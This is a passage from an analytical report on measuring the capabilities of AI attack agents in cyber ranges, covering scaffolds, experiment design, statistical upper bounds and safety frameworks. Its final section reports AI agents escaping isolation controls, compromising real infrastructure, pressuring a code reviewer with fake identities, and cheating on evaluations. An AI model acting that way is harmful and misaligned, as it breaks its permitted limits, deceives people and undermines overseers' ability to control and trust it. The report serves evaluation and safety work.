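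Lovelace and colleagues found a similar problem in the stalled runs of the original PentestGPT with Kimi K2.5. The agent usually had the evidence it needed to proceed but never turned it into a specific attack to try. They conclude that planning may limit these agents more than memory does. The newer PentestGPT's developers described a comparable failure on a longer target, where the planning model kept mapping the machine and never moved on to an attack. They blamed a design that split the work into too many small tasks, which would be a fault of the scaffold.

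Neither set of stalled runs can show whether a stronger model or a better planner would have been enough. A log can show that the agent had the information and didn't use it, but either the model's own reasoning or a prompt from the scaffold could have supplied the missing step.

### Whether better models need the scaffold less

If scaffolds only make up for weak models, the elicitation gap should shrink as models improve. Whether the gap shrinks depends on which functions the model performs and which the scaffold performs.

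For some jobs, either one is enough. In the stalled run from earlier, the agent could remember the second account because the model copied it into its notes or because the state store kept it. If the model does the job with probability $m$ and the scaffold independently does it with probability $s$, then

$$P(\text{success}) = 1-(1-m)(1-s)$$

A scaffold with $s = 0.5$ raises a weak model's chance from 20% to 60%, but a strong model's only from 80% to 90%.

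Other jobs need both. The scaffold has to pass on a clear error message, and the model has to respond to it sensibly, so

$$P(\text{success}) = m \times s$$

Improving the scaffold from $s = 0.5$ to $s = 0.9$ now raises the weak model's chance from 10% to 18% and the strong model's from 40% to 72%. These illustrative numbers show that a stronger model can gain more from the same improvement.

The Incalmo toolkit seems to fit the first formula, since later models needed it less.

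Results outside security are closer to the second. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models in three scaffolds on 139 general-assistant questions, most of which required searching the web, reading files or reasoning in several steps. The scaffolds were a simple reason-and-act loop, one with separate planning, acting and rating roles, and one that wrote a plan and then carried it out. Starace predicted in advance that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold.

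On the easier questions, the choice of scaffold generally mattered less for stronger models. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 23 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, and between 4 and 13 points for the three strongest. This pattern did not hold on the harder questions, where the gap was only 6 points for GPT-5.5 but 17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 14 for Claude Opus 4.7, or 28 for Opus if runs affected by a software fault are excluded.

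The fault mostly affected Claude runs in the two more structured scaffolds, so counting those runs as failures hid much of the benefit of structure. Excluding them could overstate that benefit if the fault was more common on difficult questions. The simple loop also had different web tools from the other two scaffolds, so part of the gap may come from tools rather than planning.

Starace ran every model with extended reasoning switched off, so a scaffold that forces a planning step may replace planning that the model would normally do on its own. This could help explain why Starace found larger effects than METR did, although the tasks and models also differed.

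### Memory as a trained skill

Developers are also moving some of the scaffold's work into the model. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 as its first model trained to work across several context windows through compaction. In this kind of training, a task continues after compaction and the reward depends on the final result, so the model can learn to write summaries that keep what it will need later and to continue working from them.

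But the scaffold still controls compaction, and a trained model may depend on a particular compaction setup. If an evaluator uses a different one, the model may do worse than it would in the product it was trained for.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of two-dimensional puzzle games, in the benchmark's official scaffold. Its score tripled when OpenAI kept the model's earlier reasoning in the context and turned on compaction. Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI has an interest in showing its model at its best, but the weights were the same in both conditions, so the improvement must have come from the scaffold.

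The same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt at Zero Energy. Because two settings can triple its score on puzzle games, those failures shouldn't be attributed to the weights until the evaluator has reported the same settings. Puzzle games are a poor guide to network intrusions, however, and better memory settings might have made no difference on Zero Energy.

Training a model for compaction doesn't always make it depend on its developer's scaffold. METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes (range 75 to 350 minutes), in line with the existing trend. METR also ran the model in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold, and saw no major improvement over its own scaffold. The model's compaction skill may have carried over to an unfamiliar scaffold, or few of the tasks may have been long enough to need it.

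What the model learned to keep in memory also matters for an attack agent. If the model trained mostly in environments that nobody else was changing, it may have learned to discard alternative routes once one works. That saves space in an undefended range but could leave the agent without options after a defender responds. Nobody appears to have tested this.

### How much of this applies with a defender

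All the defended runs in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* used Claude Opus 4.6 as the attacker, so they provide no comparison between attacking models. The best comparison of scaffolds against a defender is still Zheng and Zhu's, in which ZERO-APT and Claude Code scored the same against the weakest defender but differently against the strongest. ZERO-APT's extra feedback may explain part of that difference.

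A better model may not be better at the particular skills a defended test requires. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on short security tasks. Average success rose from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities and from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks, but only from 51% to 52% in evasion. Evasion probably matters much more when someone is watching, and the upgrade that made the difference between failure and success on Zero Energy barely improved it.

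Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports results on its hardest challenges from whichever scaffold performed best. This reduces the risk of mistaking a scaffold's limits for the model's. For a defended test, however, the evaluator would have to choose the best scaffold based on defended runs.

Speed could make a better model more resilient even if it isn't any stealthier. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in a median of 15.4 hours, almost three times as fast as GPT-6 Astra, which would leave a defender much less time to act. But that is still much longer than the 48 minutes the Opus 4.6 defender needed to detect and block an attacker on the two-organisation range.

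The scaffold results most relevant to recovery come from research outside security. On Starace's harder questions, the structured scaffolds made fewer tool calls than the simple loop but recovered more often from errors partway through a task. Ren and Zhang had the scaffold check stored facts before reusing them, which restored most of the success that agents had lost after unannounced changes. Both results suggest that a scaffold could help an attack agent recover, though neither study involved an opponent trying to prevent recovery.

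Deng and colleagues are more pessimistic, listing deceptive defences among the barriers that better tools, more reference material and improved prompts cannot overcome. This is a prediction, because they ran no tests against an active defender. In the *AgentSnare* tests, Rouxii was somewhat harder to fool than PentestGPT when both used the same model, which suggests that susceptibility to deception depends partly on the scaffold.

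## Experiments that estimate the elicitation gap

An evaluator can measure how much a defender's effect depends on the scaffold by using a crossed design, which tests every scaffold under every defender condition. The evaluator runs two or more scaffolds against the same range, with and without the defender, and compares how much each scaffold's performance drops. Repeating the experiment with a second model shows whether the result depends on the model.

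### Scaffolds crossed with defenders

Here is an example with invented success rates for one model.

| Scaffold | Undefended | Defended | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| Strong | 90% | 60% | 30 points |

The defender lowers the score by 60 points with the weak scaffold and by 30 with the strong one, so 30 of the 60 points lost were due to the weak scaffold. The other 30 aren't necessarily due to the model, because a third scaffold might lose even less.

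This estimate combines four success rates, each with its own random error. With $n$ independent runs in each of the four cells, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2+0.2\times0.8+0.9\times0.1+0.6\times0.4}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.65}{n}}$$

With 12 runs per cell, the standard error is about 23 points, and the 95% interval runs from −16 to 76. After 48 runs, the evaluator still couldn't tell whether the better scaffold helped against the defender. About 65 runs per cell, or 260 in total, would reduce the standard error to 10 points and narrow the interval to between 10 and 50. Those runs would take 2,080 hours of range time if each undefended run takes four hours and each defended run takes twelve, as at the technology company.

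Counting progress instead of complete successes can greatly reduce the number of runs an experiment needs. When Balassone and colleagues ran five attacks at the technology company against the Opus 4.6 defender, the number of machines taken had a standard deviation of about 2.4. If every cell varied that much, 12 runs per cell would give a standard error of 1.4 machines. That would be enough to detect a difference of four machines about 80% of the time.

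The evaluator should decide in advance whether to compare the percentage points each scaffold loses or the share of its undefended score it retains, because the two measures can rank scaffolds differently. Suppose defenses lower a weak scaffold's score from 20% to 10% and a strong one's from 80% to 60%. The strong scaffold loses twice as many points, but it retains 75% of its undefended score, while the weak one retains only 50%.

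Experimenters can also let the defender harden the range once, then start every defended run from a saved copy. Otherwise, one scaffold may by chance face a better-prepared network than the other.

### What existing studies have crossed

Zheng and Zhu's test of four attack agents comes closest to this design. ZERO-APT lost 15 fewer points than Claude Code when the defender changed from weakest to strongest. Even with 100 runs per cell, the standard error of that difference is about 8 points, so the 95% interval is roughly 0 to 30. ZERO-APT's extra feedback may also explain part of the difference.

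Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues compared their three agent configurations only in tests without a defender. They then chose the team version for the defended tests on the CYBER RANGES networks because it could coordinate work across network segments. That may have been the right choice, but their results can't show whether another configuration would have lost less performance against a defender.

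McFadyen and colleagues used one scaffold throughout, so they couldn't compare scaffolds. They acknowledge that a shared setup makes scores comparable but may not bring out everything the models can do.

Starace's study of general-assistant questions is the best template for the statistical analysis. Starace published the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, and completed 5,907 of 6,255 planned runs. A formal test confirmed that the scaffold's effect differed between models. An experiment with a defender could use the same test to check whether the scaffold's effect differs between defender conditions.

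Starace estimated the error by resampling whole questions instead of single attempts, because three attempts at one question tend to succeed or fail together. Evaluators with several ranges should resample whole ranges for the same reason. If all 260 runs took place on one range, they would provide a lot of evidence about that range but very little about any other.

One of Starace's comparisons shows how this kind of experiment can fail. Starace predicted that a scaffold that plans first would help most on questions with attached documents. But Claude Haiku 4.5 answered so few of these correctly (16.7% on the easier level with that scaffold) that the comparison mostly reflected its trouble with documents. On the harder level, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.5 already scored 100% on the document questions with the simple loop, so planning could not raise their scores.

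An experiment with a defender would fail in the same way if the defender held both scaffolds to zero. Under AISI's protocol for elicitation experiments, researchers set a baseline, choose the type of analysis and run a pilot study. Even five pilot runs per cell would usually show that the defender was too strong for the experiment to distinguish the scaffolds.

Varying the model as well as the scaffold also helps to explain failures. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) ran two models in several coding scaffolds on the same tasks. Success rates for a given model differed by at most 8 percentage points between scaffolds, but each scaffold had its own typical way of failing with both models, such as idle loops in one and running out of turns in another. If an attack agent keeps retrying passwords that no longer work in one scaffold, whichever model it uses, the scaffold is the more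 likely cause.

### Replacing one part at a time

A crossed design can show that one scaffold performs better against a defender, but not which part of the scaffold explains the difference. To identify that part, an evaluator can use a diagnostic substitution, which replaces one part of the scaffold with a near-perfect version supplied by the test team and leaves the rest unchanged.

| Substitution | Part it isolates | What a gain would suggest |
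|---|---|---|
| A perfect record of the agent's findings | Summaries and state store | The agent had found what it needed and then lost it |
| A message that the defender has acted | Noticing that the network has changed | The agent can adapt once it knows that it has to |
| A restart from a saved point with a clean context | A long or misleading history | Old material in the context was holding the agent back |

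The perfect record should contain only what the agent has seen. If the test team also removes each password as soon as the defender changes it, the record reveals the defender's actions to the agent. It is better to run both versions. The agent's gain from the first shows how much it loses by forgetting, and the extra gain from the second shows how much it loses by relying on outdated facts.

The message about the defender can also be more or less specific. A vague message such as "something has changed" tests whether the agent can investigate. If the message is "the administrator's password has changed", the agent only has to choose another route. An agent that improves only with the specific message probably has trouble working out what went wrong.

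Testing a restart with a clean context requires a control, because any restart gives the agent another chance. The evaluator saves the state of the range, the defender and the agent just after the defender's first response, then continues many times from that moment, sometimes with the original context and sometimes with a clean context and a short list of confirmed findings. Suppose 3 of 20 continuations succeed with the original context and 10 of 20 with the clean one. The difference is 35 percentage points with a standard error of about 14, so it is unlikely to be chance. This result applies only to that saved moment, and the evaluator would need several such moments from different runs to draw general conclusions about the agent.

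All of these substitutions also need an undefended comparison, because a perfect record might help just as much when no defender is present.

A null result is harder to interpret than a gain, because a second fault can hide the effect of fixing the first. Suppose an agent recovers only when it has the right notes, which happens half the time, and notices the change, which happens 40% of the time. If the two are independent, it recovers 20% of the time. Perfect notes raise this to 40%, a message clear enough that the agent always notices the change raises it to 50%, and both together raise it to 100%. The joint gain is 80 points, while the separate gains of 20 and 30 add up to only 50. If the agent never noticed changes, perfect notes alone would produce no gain. An evaluator who sees no gain from any single substitution should therefore test combinations before attributing the failure to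 the model.

The correctness messages in McFadyen and colleagues' study replace the model's own judgement of whether it has solved the task. They helped most on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro, where models could use them to guide further attempts.

*AGENTCYBERRANGE* goes further by supplying information that the agent never had. Liu and colleagues wrote three levels of prompt for attacks that begin after an initial break-in. The first gives only the entry point, the second adds a map of the network, and the third adds specific weaknesses and hints. With more concrete hints, the best system's success rate rose from 31.7% to 46.3% on these tasks and from 16.1% to 33.0% on web tasks. Evidently, the system had trouble finding the weaknesses. But more than half of the tasks remained unsolved, so it also had trouble using the information it was given.

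Those gains don't estimate the elicitation gap, because no scaffold could have given the agent a map that didn't exist. A perfect record is more realistic, since a good state store could in principle hold everything the agent has seen. A message about the defender falls in between, because a real attacker might build a monitor that detects closed routes, but it would sometimes be late or wrong. Substitutions therefore tend to overstate what an attacker could achieve. They are mainly useful for showing which part is worth improving. The evaluator then has to build a realistic version of that part and test it.

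### Reading failed runs and repairing the cause

Evaluators use substitutions to test a guess about what went wrong, which they usually form by reading logs. METR (2024) published example guidelines that give a procedure for this reading. The evaluator improves the agent on development tasks, scores it on separate test tasks, and sorts the remaining failures into three groups, each treated differently.

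| METR's category | Example | Treatment on the test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A bug cuts off the task instructions | Repair it |
| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical point | Leave it as a failure |
| Trade-off | A summary is too short and omits something important | Repair it, or fix it on the development tasks and leave what remains |

A spurious failure has an easy fix that would work on almost any task. A trade-off has an easy fix for the task at hand, but the fix might cause trouble elsewhere. A real failure has no obvious fix. METR counts a failure as real even if a sophisticated scaffold would fix it, as long as the scaffold would take a lot of work to build, so a real failure isn't necessarily the model's fault.

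Most of the faults that matter against a defender are trade-offs under this scheme. Among these, METR lists summaries that lose important information, giving up on an approach too easily and pursuing an unpromising one for too long. In the stalled run from the first section, the evaluator could therefore either repair the summary that dropped the second account or try to improve summaries on the development tasks and accept any remaining losses. The two choices could produce quite different scores for the same agent, so the evaluator should report which one they made.

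METR lets the evaluator repair a faulty run in three ways: fix the fault and run the task again, patch it and continue from that point, or count the run as a success. Counting it as a success is much riskier with a defender present, because the defender might have stopped the agent a few steps later. Suppose that, of 12 defended runs, 3 succeed, 4 end in scaffold faults and 5 fail for other reasons. Counting the faulty runs as failures gives a success rate of 25%, leaving them out gives 38%, and counting them as successes gives 58%. Continuing each faulty run from a saved copy of the cyber range, with the defender still running, would give a measured success rate in place of these three estimates.

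Evaluators also need to read runs and repair technical faults in every condition of the experiment. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes a search for such faults only where the commercial scaffolds had done much worse than METR's own. This one-sided search could only have helped the commercial scaffolds, so it strengthens the finding that they were no better. In an experiment that compares runs with and without defenses, repairing only the defended runs would make the agent look more resilient than it is.

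Reading every log is slow, so some evaluators use a language model to pick out the runs that need attention. NIST, the US standards institute, found that these models worked best when given concrete examples of behaviour to look for and behaviour to ignore. NIST still expects people to check runs by hand. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from a team at AISI, recommends looking for quality problems, such as refusals and tool faults, and for a model's distinctive ways of failing. For defended runs, a reviewer would also need the defender's log.

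Labels assigned from logs are only judgments until researchers test them with a repair. Deng and colleagues rightly sorted their failures from the logs alone before testing any repairs.

METR suggests that evaluators stop work on development tasks once they have dealt with every major type of failure, or with the five most important if new types are still appearing. They should then state that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically, and ideally a second team should try to prove them wrong. METR also recommends trying the whole procedure on a model whose abilities are already well known.

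This advice has a weak empirical basis. METR described it as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet run a full evaluation this way. METR's *Autonomy evals guide* adds that the method overestimates a model's capabilities if evaluators wrongly treat real failures as spurious. The advice is still a standard reference. The International Network of governments, or NAAIMES (2026), refers evaluators to METR's example protocol for questions about agents that its own guidance doesn't cover, including scaffold design.

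AISI's protocol, like METR's guidelines, instructs researchers to find and fix egregious failures, but it puts more emphasis on sharing results, including negative ones. Negative results matter for estimates of the elicitation gap because, if a team reports only the scaffold changes that worked, readers can't tell how thoroughly it searched.

### Searching for a better scaffold on a budget

An evaluator can set a budget and let software search for improvements instead of repairing faults by hand. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) set a budget of eight hours on one high-end graphics processor, which is less than $36 of computing time. They ran the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on capture-the-flag tasks written for high-school students, using 54 for development and 36 for testing. The basic agent solved 58% of the test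 tasks on a single attempt.

One study tested five ways to improve an agent: more attempts, more turns per attempt, prompts that the model rewrote after each failure, further training on the model's own successful runs, and automatic redesign of the agent's workflow. The best result was over 81% of tasks solved, a relative improvement of more than 40% over the baseline. Rewriting the prompts gave the largest gain.

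This result is now mainly of historical interest, since both the model and the tasks are far easier to beat than current ones. The 40% figure also combines the effects of rewriting prompts and making more attempts. The baseline allowed one attempt per task, while the version with rewritten prompts counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. Rewriting did contribute to the gain, since it beat the same number of repeated attempts with unchanged prompts.

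Wei and colleagues also explain why the number shouldn't be applied to defended networks. They distinguish targets that an attacker can reset from "stateful" ones, where earlier attempts have lasting effects, such as a locked account. They allow only one attempt on a stateful target, so all improvement has to happen beforehand on other tasks. Workflow redesign is one way to do this, but performance varied widely from one version to the next during the search.

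Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CyberEvolver*, separated the effect of a better scaffold from the effect of more attempts. Their system revises an agent's scaffold after failed attempts at a target, with at most 16 runs per target, and they compared it with 16 runs of the original scaffold. Across four open-weight models and four sets of security tasks, the success rate was 13.6 percentage points higher on average with the revised scaffolds. Increasing the original scaffold's attempts from 4 to 16 added only 1.4 points, so an evaluator who tested only that scaffold could easily have concluded that the models had reached their limit.

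The gains ranged from 5 to 39 points. A weak scaffold can exaggerate or hide the differences between models. On one set of 33 penetration tests, the four models scored between 24% and 61% with the original scaffold and between 61% and 73% with the revised ones, so most of the apparent difference between them disappeared. On a set of capture-the-flag tasks, however, the gap between the best and worst models grew from 19 to 26 points.

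No defender was present in these tests, and each failed attempt used up only one of the system's 16 runs. On a monitored network, several failures in a row would probably have alerted someone. The system also revised its scaffold on the same target it was then scored on, and Fan and colleagues did not study whether a scaffold revised for one target would do better on another.

One of their comparisons suggests that such lessons may not transfer well between targets. They tested ACE, a method that keeps written advice from earlier attempts. With Kimi K2.5, ACE solved 45.5% of the penetration tests when all targets shared one set of advice and 54.5% when each target had its own. The second version also had 16 attempts per target instead of 4, which may explain part of the improvement.

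### Testing on new ranges and new defenders

A search can also produce a scaffold that only looks better. Suppose an evaluator tries ten scaffolds, each with a true success rate of 50%, and runs each one 12 times. The highest-scoring one will average about 72% by luck alone. Fresh runs of that scaffold would correct this error, but they wouldn't show whether the search had tuned it too closely to one network or opponent.

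To find that out, the evaluator needs ranges and defenders that weren't used in tuning. New ranges alone aren't enough, because a scaffold can also be overfitted to a defender. If the defender used in tuning blocks connections but never changes passwords, the tuned scaffold may never recheck whether its passwords still work. A scaffold tuned against the misdirected defender on the two-organisation range would be set up as if defenders made no difference.

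The evaluator should also run the original, untuned scaffold in every test. These success rates are invented.

| Test | Untuned scaffold | Tuned scaffold | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same range, same defender | 30% | 70% | 40 points |
| New range, same defender | 20% | 50% | 30 points |
| Same range, new defender | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| New range, new defender | 20% | 25% | 5 points |

The tuned scaffold scores 20 points lower on the new range. The untuned scaffold also does worse there, so the drop reflects a harder range and not just overfitting. Three quarters of the gain from tuning carries over. Against the new defender, only a quarter of the gain remains, which suggests that tuning mostly fitted the scaffold to the first defender's behavior.

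Which row matters most depends on the attacker. The last row best fits someone who attacks many organisations without preparing for any of them. Wei and colleagues suggest that an attacker could build a copy of its target's network and practise on it. A well-funded group might do this, but it would find the people and software defending the network much harder to copy, so the third row is a better guide to what it could do.

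## Stating an upper bound in a safety assessment

When an attack agent steals a file from a defended range, the run proves that the model can do at least that much. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes demonstrated capabilities as a lower bound. The same model might have gone further with a better scaffold, a larger budget or more attempts. To argue that a model is safe to release, an assessor usually needs an upper bound, a claim that a realistic attacker could achieve no more than a stated amount.

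Even a lower bound requires a success achieved without cheating. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so someone has to read the log before counting a success.

Three things can make a measured score lower than what an attacker could achieve. The evaluator may have run the test too few times to see a success, which is sampling error. A better scaffold may already exist, or a skilled team may be able to build one now. Conditions may also change after the assessment, for example if someone publishes a better scaffold or tokens become cheaper. Repeating the test reduces only the sampling error.

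### What twelve failures can show

Suppose an attack agent fails in all of $n$ independent defended runs. If its true success rate is $p$, the probability of that result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this probability 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1-0.05^{1/n}$$

| Runs, all failures | Highest true success rate at 95% confidence | Range time at 12 hours per run |
|---|---|---|
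| 1 | 95% | 12 hours |
| 5 | 45% | 60 hours |
| 12 | 22% | 144 hours |
| 29 | 10% | 348 hours |
| 59 | 5% | 708 hours |

An agent with a 22% success rate would fail all 12 runs in about one test in twenty. Twelve runs therefore can't show with 95% confidence that an agent's success rate is below 22%, even if all of them fail. One success in the 12 runs would raise the upper bound on its success rate to 34%.

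Most published defended tests are near the top of this table. Balassone and colleagues' attackers took no machines in five runs against the Opus 4.6 defender on the two-organisation range. That result is compatible with an attacker taking at least one machine in up to 45% of such runs. The attacker imitated a different hacking group in each run, so the 45% bounds the average rate across the five groups.

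The bound also applies to a single attempt. If the true rate were 22% and an attacker made five independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 71%.

These numbers apply only to the scaffold, range and defender in the test, and the attackers at the technology company did much better against the weaker defender. An assessor making a claim about ordinary companies should therefore test against the weakest defender the claim covers.

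### Allowing for better scaffolds

The most direct approach is to test several scaffolds and report the highest bound among them. If five scaffolds each fail all 12 of their runs, the upper bound for the best of the five is 22%. Pooling all 60 runs would give a bound of 5%, but that bound applies only to the average scaffold, and an attacker would use the best one.

A team can test only the scaffolds it has found or thought of, and these may share a weakness. The four older scaffolds that PentestGPT v2 outperformed seem to have shared one. Asking a second team to build its own scaffold reduces this risk, though both teams could still miss the same idea.

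Budget curves help evaluators account for attackers who would use a larger budget than the evaluation did. However, McFadyen and colleagues warn that a curve may level off because of a turn cap, a timeout or poor context management, even if the model could do more. If an agent keeps losing passwords when it summarizes its context, a flat curve is weak evidence of how the model would perform in a scaffold that stores state better. Evaluators can partly address this by checking why runs ended and repeating the largest-budget runs with a second scaffold.

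Results at small budgets matter too. McFadyen and colleagues point out that they show what less-resourced attackers could do, while results at large budgets show what well-funded ones could do. An assessment that states an upper bound therefore has to specify which kind of attacker the bound applies to.

### Allowing for later improvements

No test can measure a scaffold that doesn't exist yet. Similarly, *Declare and Justify* (2024) notes that evaluators can only infer what future models will do from the ones they have. It argues that evaluators should state the assumptions behind such inferences so that others can challenge them.

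An assessor could make the assumption explicit by asking several experts how much the best public scaffold will raise this score over the next year, then using a figure from the high end of their answers. Such forecasts may be badly wrong. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is hard to bound risk confidently even over a few months. That argument concerns humans losing control of AI, where the science is less developed than in cyber testing. But cyber forecasts have also been wrong. For example, two new models exceeded both of AISI's estimated trends for time horizons.

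Leaving out the forecast amounts to predicting no improvement. Past forecasting errors are a good reason to use wide ranges and to let an assessment expire after months rather than years.

A fixed safety margin is simpler. A company might treat a model as having reached a threshold once its score comes within 20 percentage points of it. The right margin depends on how well the scaffold has been tuned, so 20 points could be far too few for a rough scaffold and far too many after specialists have spent months on it. But a company that fixes the margin before testing can't shrink it after seeing an inconvenient result, and past gaps between scaffolds offer some guidance on its size. A 10-point margin would not have covered PentestGPT v2's lead of 24 to 31 points over the best older scaffold. That lead came from short web challenges with no defender, so nobody yet knows the right margin for a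 defended test.

Retesting can catch improvements that nobody predicted, but attackers may already have had access to them by then. How much this matters depends on how the model is released. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can restrict access after a bad result, so the margin needs to cover only the time until the next test. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't take them back, so the margin has to cover the whole time that anyone might use the model.

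Full defended tests are too expensive to repeat for every new scaffold. An evaluator could save a copy of the range and defender, run each important new scaffold against it a few times, and repeat the full test only if the agent gets noticeably further. According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI plans a similar split between cheap "Scalable Evaluations" and less frequent, more rigorous "Deep Dives".

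### When the margins are too generous

Adding these allowances together can make every model look dangerous. Suppose a release rule requires a success rate below 50%, and a model fails all 12 of its defended runs.

| Allowance | Moderate | Generous |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error (0 of 12) | 22 points | 22 points |
| Better scaffolds available now | 14 points | 39 points |
| Later improvements (invented) | 10 points | 10 points |
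| Total | 46% | 71% |

The 14 and 39 points are the average and largest gains from automatic scaffold revision in Fan and colleagues' *CyberEvolver*. They are only placeholders here because that study had no defender. With the generous allowance, the model breaks the rule even with no successes. Since no score can be lower than zero, every other model would break it too, and the rule could not distinguish safe models from dangerous ones.

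Better testing is part of the answer. With 59 failures instead of 12, the allowance for sampling error falls from 22 points to 5, and the generous total falls to 54%. If the evaluator also tunes the scaffold against the defender, a measured gain replaces much of the assumed one. A developer who thinks the margin is unfair can therefore fund the testing that would reduce it.

The generous total is also too pessimistic because it assumes that the evaluator was unlucky in all 12 runs, missed the largest scaffold gain and then saw further progress. Neither total is a 95% bound, because only the first row comes from a statistical calculation.

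An assessor can check whether the margins are the right size by applying them to models tested a year or two ago and comparing each resulting bound with the best result anyone has since achieved with that model. The margins are too large if nearly all the bounds are far too high, and too small if several are too low.

The consequences can also depend on why a model exceeded the threshold. A measured success rate above the threshold is a strong reason to withhold the model. If the measured rate is below the threshold and only the added margin takes it over, a shorter retest interval or release to a limited group of users may be enough.

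### What the EU code requires

The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a set of commitments for developers whose general-purpose models could pose systemic risks under the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter lists cyberattacks among those risks. Signatories agree to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and minimise the risk of underestimating the model's capabilities. They must be at least as good at elicitation as the attackers in their risk scenarios, and must test the model with scaffolds and tools that match those they expect people to use with it.

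The code also covers practical causes of low scores. Evaluation teams should have enough computing power for long runs and reruns, and engineers to fix the bugs and refusals that artificially lower results. The code gives 20 business days as an adequate minimum for most evaluations.

Developers have to define risk tiers by capability, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Showing that a model is below a tier requires an upper bound on its capability, so the code requires a safety margin that accounts for under-elicitation, capability improvements after the assessment and the past accuracy of similar assessments. The code doesn't specify the size of the margin. It also requires lighter tests at trigger points during a model's life, such as a change in inference compute, and a review of the developer's safety framework at least every 12 months.

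The code doesn't specify how much money or skill the attackers in a misuse scenario should have. Its separate part on protecting model weights from theft describes a non-state threat as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. An assessor could reasonably use that description for a capable criminal group. AISI estimates that a run of 100 million tokens costs $85, so 1% of the €1 million would pay for more than 100 runs. Most defended tests use a dozen or fewer.

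The code's requirements for model evaluations don't mention active defenders. They do include external validity, which developers can demonstrate partly by documenting how the test environment differs from the real world. A developer using an undefended range could therefore document the missing defender as a difference from a monitored company network, but it isn't required to add one to the test.

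METR (2025) drafted an example safety framework that draws on the code and also includes state-of-the-art elicitation and appropriate safety margins.

### What the company frameworks require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage of at least several hundred billion dollars. The April 2025 version treats the result of any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on capability, according to AI Lab Watch. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit the EU code and California law, but it kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

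OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, describes Astra as meeting the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity "with the right tools and access", so the rating depends on what the model can do with good elicitation. The targets have to be "well-protected", but that could mean strong passwords and up-to-date software with nobody monitoring them, so it is unclear whether the model has to succeed against an active defender.

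OpenAI's terms may soon change. The company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it would revise the framework to bring together safeguards for training and deployment.

In 2024, *Declare and Justify* described Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework as attempts to estimate whether current models have dangerous capabilities and predict whether future ones will. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares eight developers' practices with the EU code, reports that Anthropic used flexible token limits in its cyber tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but tests of one model don't show what Anthropic's policy requires. Neither paper establishes what the two policies now require on scaffolds or active defenders, so an assessor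 should check the version in force when the company tested the model.

### The cost of stronger elicitation

Evaluators often remove restrictions that apply to ordinary users so they can find out what a determined attacker could do with a model. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) shows what can go wrong. AISI ran seven models on two cyber ranges, 122 runs in all, to compare the ranges. It had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block dangerous requests.

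In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that only human vigilance had prevented harm in several cases.

Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. These figures do not reliably indicate how often either model would behave this way elsewhere, since most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent. A faulty prompt also led agents in some runs to believe the task had no solution within the rules, although other agents broke the rules when they had the instructions they needed.

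The runs involved in the incident were also not independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. If agents can leave material on the open internet, resetting the range doesn't fully reset the test, and the upper-bound formula, which assumes independent runs, no longer strictly applies.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a similar incident at OpenAI. Models undergoing internal cyber tests with reduced safeguards got past the controls that isolated them, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

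AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most evaluation work could resume with live monitoring of runs and tighter controls on internet access. It had also reassessed how it designs its tests. Its evaluators now have to justify giving an agent internet access, which was previously routine on its cyber ranges.

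These changes were necessary, but they make an upper bound harder to establish. A real attacker's agent can look up documentation and download tools. A test agent that can't do this may score too low, so evaluators need to allow a larger margin for better elicitation. They could recover some of the lost performance by putting approved tools and reference material inside the range.

In a defended test, the agent may mistake a live monitor that blocks an out-of-scope action for the defender and waste time responding to it. If the monitor ends the run, the evaluator could credit the defender with stopping an attack it never noticed. The evaluator should log the monitor's actions separately and count any run the monitor ends as unfinished.

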